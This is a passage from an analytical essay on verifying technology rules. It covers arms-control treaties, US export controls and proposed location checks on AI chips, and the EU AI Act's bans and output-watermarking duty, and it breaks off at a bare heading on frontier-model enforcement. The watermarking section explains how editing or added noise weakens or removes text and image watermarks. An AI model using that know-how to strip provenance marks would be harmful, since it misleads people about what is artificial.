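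The last group contains only the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for the theory because nobody can verify compliance with it. They predict similar trouble for limits on military AI.

Chemical weapons fit the theory well. The chemicals are hard to distinguish from civilian goods, but few military units handle them, so governments could accept close inspection. But the chemical industry is large, and it pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. The INF treaty also fits. Shorter-range missiles have many military uses, and both sides feared that inspectors would learn about other weapons, so they agreed to end inspections after 13 years. As a result, no inspectors could examine the 9M729 missile.

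The evidence is thinner than the number of cases suggests. The group with the best prospects has only two members, and the ratings depend on judgement. The theory mainly explains which agreements governments can reach, and a treaty that meets its conditions can still fail, as the INF treaty did. Nuclear tests also do not fit the theory easily, because the difficulty is telling an explosion from an earthquake, not a weapon from a civilian product.

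The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in 1972, and Vaynman has also co-written two different explanations of why they succeeded the second time. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that satellites could already see Soviet launch sites in 1962, but that military missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and were easy to recognise. Both changes probably helped, but we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

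### When politics matters more

The INF talks failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987 over the same missiles, so technology cannot explain the difference. Bohlen and colleagues give political reasons. The Soviet Union had hoped that protests in Western Europe would keep new American missiles out. Once the missiles arrived, Soviet leaders had a reason to trade their own away. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, also wanted to spend less on the military. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues more generally that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

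Politics also helped to end the treaty. *The INF Treaty* (2019) suggests that the treaty's rigidity played a key role, as Russia increasingly resented a ban on missiles that other countries could build. According to Blair and Schwartz, about 95 per cent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. They think a limit might have lasted longer than a total ban because each side could have kept some missiles to counter China's, although a limit would have brought back the problem of the 101st missile.

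New START ended when its term ran out on February 5, 2026, after the one extension it allowed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. That period has passed, and talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Trump wants a treaty that includes China, which has a much smaller arsenal and is reluctant to join, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

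*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a November meeting in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. No treaty currently limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may deploy. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that designing inspections is useful only once both sides are willing to make a deal.

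## AI chips: sales bans and proposed location checks

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to limit, but the chips that run AI are easier to control than the software, because each chip must be made in a factory, while anyone who has a trained model can copy the file. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so a country gains little from smuggling in a few.

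The United States has banned the sale of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Congress may soon also mandate that exporters be able to verify where their chips are.

### The performance thresholds

The ban applies to chips above a performance limit. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

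TPP = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Like the key length of an encryption program, this figure is in the product's specification, and a laboratory can check it.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-speed condition and added a test based on processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much weaker at training models but still good at running them.

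| Nvidia chip | TPP | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Illegal without a licence since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, then possible again from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Possible with a licence since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Illegal without a licence, which the government presumes it will refuse |

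These redesigned chips all complied with the rule, just as Netscape's 40-bit browser complied with the encryption export ban. They show that a clear threshold is easy to enforce, but companies can easily design products to stay within it.

### Changes of policy in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but reversed that decision in July. By October, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, Nvidia was developing another chip for China, the B30A, which was more powerful than the H100 but close to the American limits.

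The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, went further in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

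The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fall just under the limit. The ban on chips like the H200 now allows sales under licence.

### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of the restricted chips in China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025, for the Center for a New American Security, that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is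 enough for 750,000 to a million chips. The two estimates are hard to compare because the first covers one year and the second seems to be a running total.

If the charges are true, prosecutions give a minimum for the amount of smuggling. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the largest case came in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. One of them was a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). At roughly $35,000 for a chip and its share of a server, $2.5 billion would buy about 70,000 chips. Even if the shipments took two years, this group alone would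 have handled more chips per year than the low end of the 2024 estimate for the whole trade.

The Super Micro case also shows how an artifact check can fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts the allegation that the defendants set up non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. It recommends that inspectors check that the equipment runs. An inspector can also verify a working chip's identity using the cryptographic key inside it, which is much harder to fake than a label.

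BIS has few people to do this. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still be too little.

The way Nvidia sells chips also makes the bans harder to enforce. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, but others buy from server makers or a large, scattered network of resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable under American law, but prosecutors may need another government to arrest and extradite them.

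One unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and notes that some of the chips may have gone to China. House Democrats have asked for records of the government's investigation, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

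### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use chips without smuggling them by renting computing power from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and sending their work there over the internet. The export rules covered the shipment of chips, so they did not apply to these rentals, in which no chip entered China.

BIS closed much of this route on November 19, 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200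 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence by February 17, 2027, to continue serving them. Under the rule, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

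The rental rule is harder to enforce than the ban on shipments because examining a chip doesn't reveal who is renting it. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and a customer may hide its owner behind other companies. Carmakers face the same problem when they certify that none of their software comes from a Chinese-controlled supplier.

The rule seems to have affected companies that operate openly. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out. Some of that business may resume under licence, and some may move to operators that check their customers less carefully.

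### Finding a chip from signal delay

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that nobody could know where a chip was after export, or who owned it. The leading proposal for locating chips measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return.

Each advanced chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature, which only that chip can produce, and records how long the reply took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

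Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

d = 200 × t / 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but not on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan, a Chinese island nearly 2,000 kilometres away. If the landmark is in Hanoi, about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, a 10-millisecond reply wouldn't rule out China, and the chip would have to answer in about one millisecond to do so.

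The distance is a maximum because cables wind and network equipment adds delay. A chip in the next building might take 10 milliseconds to answer on a busy network. A slow reply therefore fails to show that a chip has stayed in place, but it isn't evidence that the chip has moved. Deliberately slowing the reply enlarges the area where the chip could be, but can't make a distant chip look close. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would treat the limit for a 10-millisecond reply as 1,500 kilometres.

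Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method that uses past delays for each landmark to find the chip's most likely position. This method is more precise, but a cheater can distort the result by making the connection unusually slow or fast. Both methods fail if someone steals a chip's key or takes control of a landmark.

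The cost is small for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's software would cost under $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia is developing its own version, which will appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described the method as feasible in two to four years, with relatively low precision. Avellar and Grunewald now include it among measures that would take about one year.

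### What a location check leaves out

A valid reply shows that a particular chip was running within a certain distance of a landmark at a certain moment. It doesn't show what the chip was computing, which inspectors would need to know to monitor training runs under a treaty. A chip in Malaysia also gives the same reply whether its owner or a remote Chinese tenant is using it, so location checks would do almost nothing to enforce the new rental rule.

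A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't respond to a location check. If a chip doesn't respond, it may be broken, in storage or in China, and someone has to find out which.

Chip inspectors have one advantage over inspectors who look for undeclared microbes or nuclear material. Every chip is made in a known factory and has a serial number, so a register could list all new chips before anyone could hide one. Inspectors could then check chips against the register and identify any that were missing. The register would be less complete for chips already sold, especially those that have passed through several resellers.

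With such a register, BIS could also test for diversion without visiting. Avellar and Grunewald describe random return requests, in which an owner has a day or two to send a chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or a similar office. Suppose a data centre has bought 1,000 chips and secretly sent 100 to China. By the sampling formula from nuclear inspection, requests for 30 chips chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that is missing:

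P ≈ 1 − (1 − 30/1,000)^100 ≈ 0.95

The burden on honest owners would be modest, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location checking. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips to show whether they have reached a forbidden destination.

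The bill lets the department decide what counts as a location check. A signal from the chip would qualify, but so could inspections or a statement from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice affects enforcement because a company's statement, unlike a signal or an inspection, does not let an outsider check the chip.

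The March 2026 text allows "periodic" inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise owners can move the evidence before anyone arrives. The text doesn't rule out surprise inspections, but it doesn't require them.

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely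 to become law. One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would take the decision on selling Blackwell-class chips to China away from BIS by barring those sales for at least 18 months.

### Objections from Nvidia and Beijing

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argues that built-in controls would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack, as the wiretap functions in telephone networks did. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill does not require anything that could impair a chip, such as a kill switch or a feature that disables it outside a permitted area. A chip that only responds to a timing request reveals its rough position and gives no one access to its owner's data.

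This answers the objection to the current bill better than it answers the worry about stricter laws that may follow. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review he plans a stricter one in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Someone other than the owner could then stop the chip from working.

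The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, but in December 2025 it had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Its own work on location checks makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. However, a tool that customers choose to install is easier to build than one that must work even when an owner tries to fake a chip's location, and the association is right that the harder kind is largely untested.

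The Chinese government objects that American chips with tracking features would be a security risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In January 2026, however, China let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

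Beijing's objection to the location check is no reason to leave it out of chips that the United States does not want in China. The objection matters more for chips with an export licence, because buyers who distrust them may choose Chinese chips instead. Customers in other countries might have similar doubts. Supporters reply that the check gives only a rough location, so Washington would learn little about a lawful buyer beyond what is already in the export papers.

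### Whether the mandate replaces the ban

The Chip Security Act would leave the ban on sales to China in place. It would mainly raise the chance of detecting a diverted chip, without adding many inspectors.

If a location check shows that a smuggled chip is in Shenzhen, American officials can't seize it, and the bill does not require a way to switch it off. They can only punish the people who let it leave, or refuse to sell them more. That should deter a data centre that needs new chips every year. A shell company that plans to make one large purchase and disappear has much less to lose, so BIS would still have to check buyers before the sale.

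Mandatory location checks could replace some of the restrictions on other countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without them BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which drives customers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. If regular checks could confirm that chips in Malaysia were still there, the government would have less reason to require a licence for each sale to that country. But the government also wants to keep Chinese companies from renting those chips, and it would still have to rely on what the data centres know about their customers to prevent that.

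## AI applications in EU law: banned uses and required marking of output

While the American chip rules try to control who can run advanced AI, the European Union's AI Act mostly regulates what companies do with it, through both bans and mandates. Article 5 forbids certain uses. Article 50 requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking duty began on August 2, 2026, but companies with systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. A ban on AI that undresses people in photographs also took effect on December 2, so there is little evidence yet on either rule.

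### Ten banned uses

Eight of the bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2, 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act, added the last two bans in the table.

| Banned use of AI | Where an investigator would find most of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm | The system's design and its effects on users |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm | The system's design and its effects on users |
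| Scoring people on their behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result | An organisation's records |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile | Police records |
| Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV | Partly the database's search results |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | An employer's or school's software |
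| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, politics or sexual orientation | An organisation's software |
| Identifying people live in public places for the police, with exceptions | Police systems |
| Generating realistic intimate images of real people without their consent | The output |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | The output |

Emotion recognition at work is among the hardest of the banned uses to detect. The software may run on an internal server and show its results only to managers, so an inspector would first have to learn that it exists. Finding it does not prove a violation, because a call centre may use such a program to gauge the mood of its customers but not of its staff. An authority is probably most likely to hear of a violation through complaints from employees.

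A regulator can prove unlawful use of AI once it can examine a company's systems. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, for using software to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. The authority applied data protection law because the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act.

Face databases are easier to detect from outside because a company that sells searches has to show customers what it holds. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building such a database, also under data protection law. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it, so punishing the violation was harder than proving it.

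### The ban on undressing apps

The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The new ban covers both general tools like Grok and apps made to undress people, but treats them differently.

The ban is an ordinary one for a company that offers an undressing app, and the app's advertising may be enough to prove its purpose. A company that offers a general tool breaks the law only if users can predictably get banned images from it without significant technical changes and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. For general tools, the ban therefore works as a mandate to install safeguards. Those suggested in the regulation are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Safeguards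 are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent banned images or make them sufficiently unlikely. One nude image from a general tool is not enough to prove a violation, because an investigator also has to show that others can reproduce the result and that better safeguards were reasonable.

Even for a dedicated app, the investigator has to consider consent, because the ban does not cover images that the person shown has explicitly agreed to. Under the regulation, the provider of such an app should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. An investigator could test this by uploading a volunteer's photograph without proof of consent. If the app still generates a nude image of the volunteer, it has no working consent check.

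Consent is no defence for child abuse material. A tester who generates it to check an AI system may be committing a crime. The regulation allows compliance testing where national law permits it, but journalists and researchers may not have this protection, which would leave fewer people able to check these systems.

Disputes are likely near the boundary of the ban, as they were with missile ranges. The ban doesn't cover an app that puts a real woman in a bikini, because no intimate parts show, or one that makes cartoonish pictures. The act also exempts people who use a system for private purposes, so if a pupil makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph at home, the police have to rely on criminal law.

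The suppliers are easy to find but often hard to act against, because most of the harm is on small sites, often based offshore. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, used only Google to search 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated images of eight members, all women, and found 22 members on pages that linked to an undressing app beside the politician's biography or portrait. The audit preceded the ban, so it does not measure compliance.

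The European Commission, the EU's executive, began with the companies that lead people to undressing apps. On December 2 it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act.

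### How a mark gets into an image or a text

The simplest mark is metadata, text stored in the file alongside the picture. A company can sign it cryptographically so that others can detect changes. But re-encoding or resizing the picture, taking a screenshot of it, or uploading it to a platform can remove the signed record or make it invalid (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*).

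An invisible watermark is a pattern of slight changes to many of an image's pixels, which people cannot see but a matching detector can read. Software can add the pattern to a finished image, or the generator can build it in while making the image. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes marks added afterwards as more vulnerable to changes in an image's geometry.

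In text, the mark has to lie in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and often several tokens would fit. In a simple scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate token, and the model favours those that score 1. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores. They average about 0.5 in ordinary text and 0.5 + ε in marked text, where ε is the strength of the mark. The mark is weaker in predictable passages because the model has fewer suitable tokens to choose from.

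Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate how much editing weakens such a mark. Suppose each score depends on its own token and the h tokens before it, and an editor replaces a share δ of the tokens at random. The average score falls to

0.5 + ε × (1 − δ)^(h + 1)

Google's text watermark generally uses the four preceding tokens to mark each token. If an editor replaces a tenth of the tokens, 59 per cent (0.9^5) of the mark's strength remains, and the detector needs nearly three times as much text to reach the same confidence level.

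Editing can hide the mark, especially in short texts. Suppose the mark raises the average score of a 200-token text to 0.65. The test that Delbianco and colleagues use requires an average above about 0.61 to keep false alarms to at most 1 per cent, so the detector would usually recognise the original text. If an editor replaced a tenth of the tokens, the expected average would fall to 0.59, and the detector would usually miss the text.

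Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking must watermark texts longer than 200 tokens. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports roughly 190 signatories. Google has marked text since 2024, while OpenAI built a text watermark but withheld it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models.

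Kazempourradi and colleagues compared watermarks with digital fingerprints on altered copies of images. Messaging services can also use such fingerprints to find known abuse images. At least one of the two methods worked on 69 per cent of the altered copies. Detectors can also report marks that are not there. The standard detector for the TrustMark watermark did this for 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the version. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the particular message the mark should contain.

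People who want to deceive can try to remove watermarks deliberately. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it removes invisible watermarks from the pixels. A company could therefore mark everything it generates, as the law requires, and the fakes that matter most might still circulate unmarked.

### Testing a generator from outside

To check whether a company marks its output, a tester can open an ordinary account, generate some images and run a detector on them. If the system leaves 5 per cent of its images unmarked, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one:

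P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^60 ≈ 0.95

A company would find it hard to distinguish this tester from a customer, whereas Volkswagen's software could recognise a laboratory test. But the company might mark images only in its free version, or only in its own app and not for businesses that rent its model, so the tester has to sample each version and each means of access separately.

For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before the marking duty applied. They took 10 from companies that use their own models, 30 from the top results in Google's and Apple's app stores, and 10 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They made at least two images with each generator, inspected the metadata, ran the available detectors and read the documentation.

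The study found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38 per cent, though five of those marked only some images. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both. Marks were much more common among companies with their own models, appearing in eight systems out of ten. Nine of the 50 systems put a visible label on their images, but users of five could avoid it, in some cases by paying. The study counts the other four, or 8 per cent of all the systems, as adequately labelling deepfakes, which the act requires separately.

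These figures describe what companies did before the law required it, and no one appears to have repeated the audit since. They still suggest where enforcement will be difficult. Only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face had a provider based in the EU. Marks also tended to disappear when one company built an app on another's model. Article 50 covers the finished app, not the model, although the act places other duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since many apps use the same few models, Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that marking would be easier to enforce against model developers. The tanker rules had a similar advantage because a few shipyards built ships for many owners.

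A tester also needs the right detector. Meta said it used an invisible watermark but had not released a detector for it at the time of the survey, so an image that seems unmarked may contain a hidden mark. The code of practice requires signatories to provide detection, but lets them restrict access to text detectors whose results could mislead, as long as verified experts can still use them.

Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. *Watermarks Without Verification* notes that Article 50 does not require a shared test, an independent audit or a detector outside the companies' control. Regulators can demand access to a system, but independent researchers,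 such as those who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, cannot.

Even with a detector, it may be unclear what counts as a violation. An image with no mark is strong evidence of one, unless the system only did standard editing, which is exempt. A mark that disappears when someone resizes the image is harder to judge, because the act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible and sets no numerical threshold. The American braking standard, by contrast, specifies the speeds and the required result for each test.

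### Who enforces the act

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can enter a company's premises, copy records and order access to a system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. National authorities supervise most other systems, including small apps that run on someone else's model.

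Member states had to name these authorities by August 2, 2025. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not, according to the Greens' press release *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026). By that count, 24 of the 27 countries have named an authority, though this does not show how many have the staff to investigate. Belgium's parliament has not yet set a date to vote on the law that would empower its regulator.

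In early August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor either. Denmark was not among the three countries in November, so it may have appointed one by then, or the two counts may differ in what they include. The amending regulation cites delays in setting up authorities as one reason for postponing the act's rules on high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the bans.

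When the new ban took effect, the Commission had announced no case or fine under Article 5, although the older bans had applied for 22 months. National authorities may have their own investigations. In the three countries without an authority, victims can still go to court, or complain to the AI Office about the systems it supervises. The members of parliament want the Commission to look for violations itself instead of waiting for complaints.

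### What a violator stands to lose

According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

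The lower cap on fines for small companies weakens the ban where it is most needed. A small company with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €70,000 for breaking a ban and €30,000 for failing to mark output. If it made a profit of €300,000 from an undressing app, then even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum, it would be €230,000 ahead. If marking its images would cost €5,000, the €30,000 fine would deter it from skipping the work once the chance of being fined reached one in six. Authorities can also order the undressing app off the market, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but both are difficult if the company is abroad.

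A large company has much more to lose under either rule, because 7 per cent of its turnover may far exceed what it earns from one forbidden feature, and because it has other products to sell in Europe. For such companies, the harder question is whether their marks and safeguards are good enough.

Nobody has measured compliance with the undressing ban or the marking duty since December 2. Both rules are easier to check than the ban on emotion recognition at work because outsiders can sample the output. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the undressing ban until January 8, 2027, and signatories of the code must make their watermark detectors interoperable by February 2. After that, a repeat of the 2025 audit could measure compliance with the marking duty, and a similar survey of undressing apps could measure compliance with the ban.

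## Frontier AI models: safety duties and what testing can show

A regulator needs only an ordinary account and a few dozen images to check whether an image generator marks its output. No comparable check exists for whether a frontier model, one of the strongest AI models of its time, might help someone attack a power grid or might itself act against its developer's instructions. Laws on frontier models mostly require developers to look for such dangers, record what they find and report accidents.

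### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI among the risks.

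The act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Most relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act largely copies SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

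| Duty | Where it applies | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan for managing severe risks, and follow it | EU code, California, New York | Process duty |
| Assess each new model and report the results | EU, California, New York | Process duty |
| Report serious incidents | EU code (within 2 to 15 days), California (15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger), New York (72 hours) | Process duty |
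| Publish a summary of the training data | EU | Process duty |
| Keep risks at an acceptable level | EU code | Performance standard, but the developer defines "acceptable" |
| Encrypt stored models and keep a register of the devices that hold them | EU code | Design requirement, though a developer may use an equivalent measure |

Most of the rules are process duties, as Coglianese and Lazer would predict for a fast-changing technology whose results are hard to measure. None of the laws sets a maximum failure rate for models in testing.

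The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that ban, the state would have had to prove how dangerous a model was before it had hurt anyone. The governor and the legislature dropped the ban when they rewrote the bill to match California's.

California's law makes it illegal for a developer to break its own published plan. This gives the state something definite to enforce, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits to ten specific tests violates its plan if it skips any of them, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate evaluation".

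The laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation that went into training them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the two American states start at 10^26. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25. Anyone with a copy of a model can count its parameters, but the amount of training text appears only in the developer's records. The EU therefore requires developers to notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model.

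### Enforcement since August 2026

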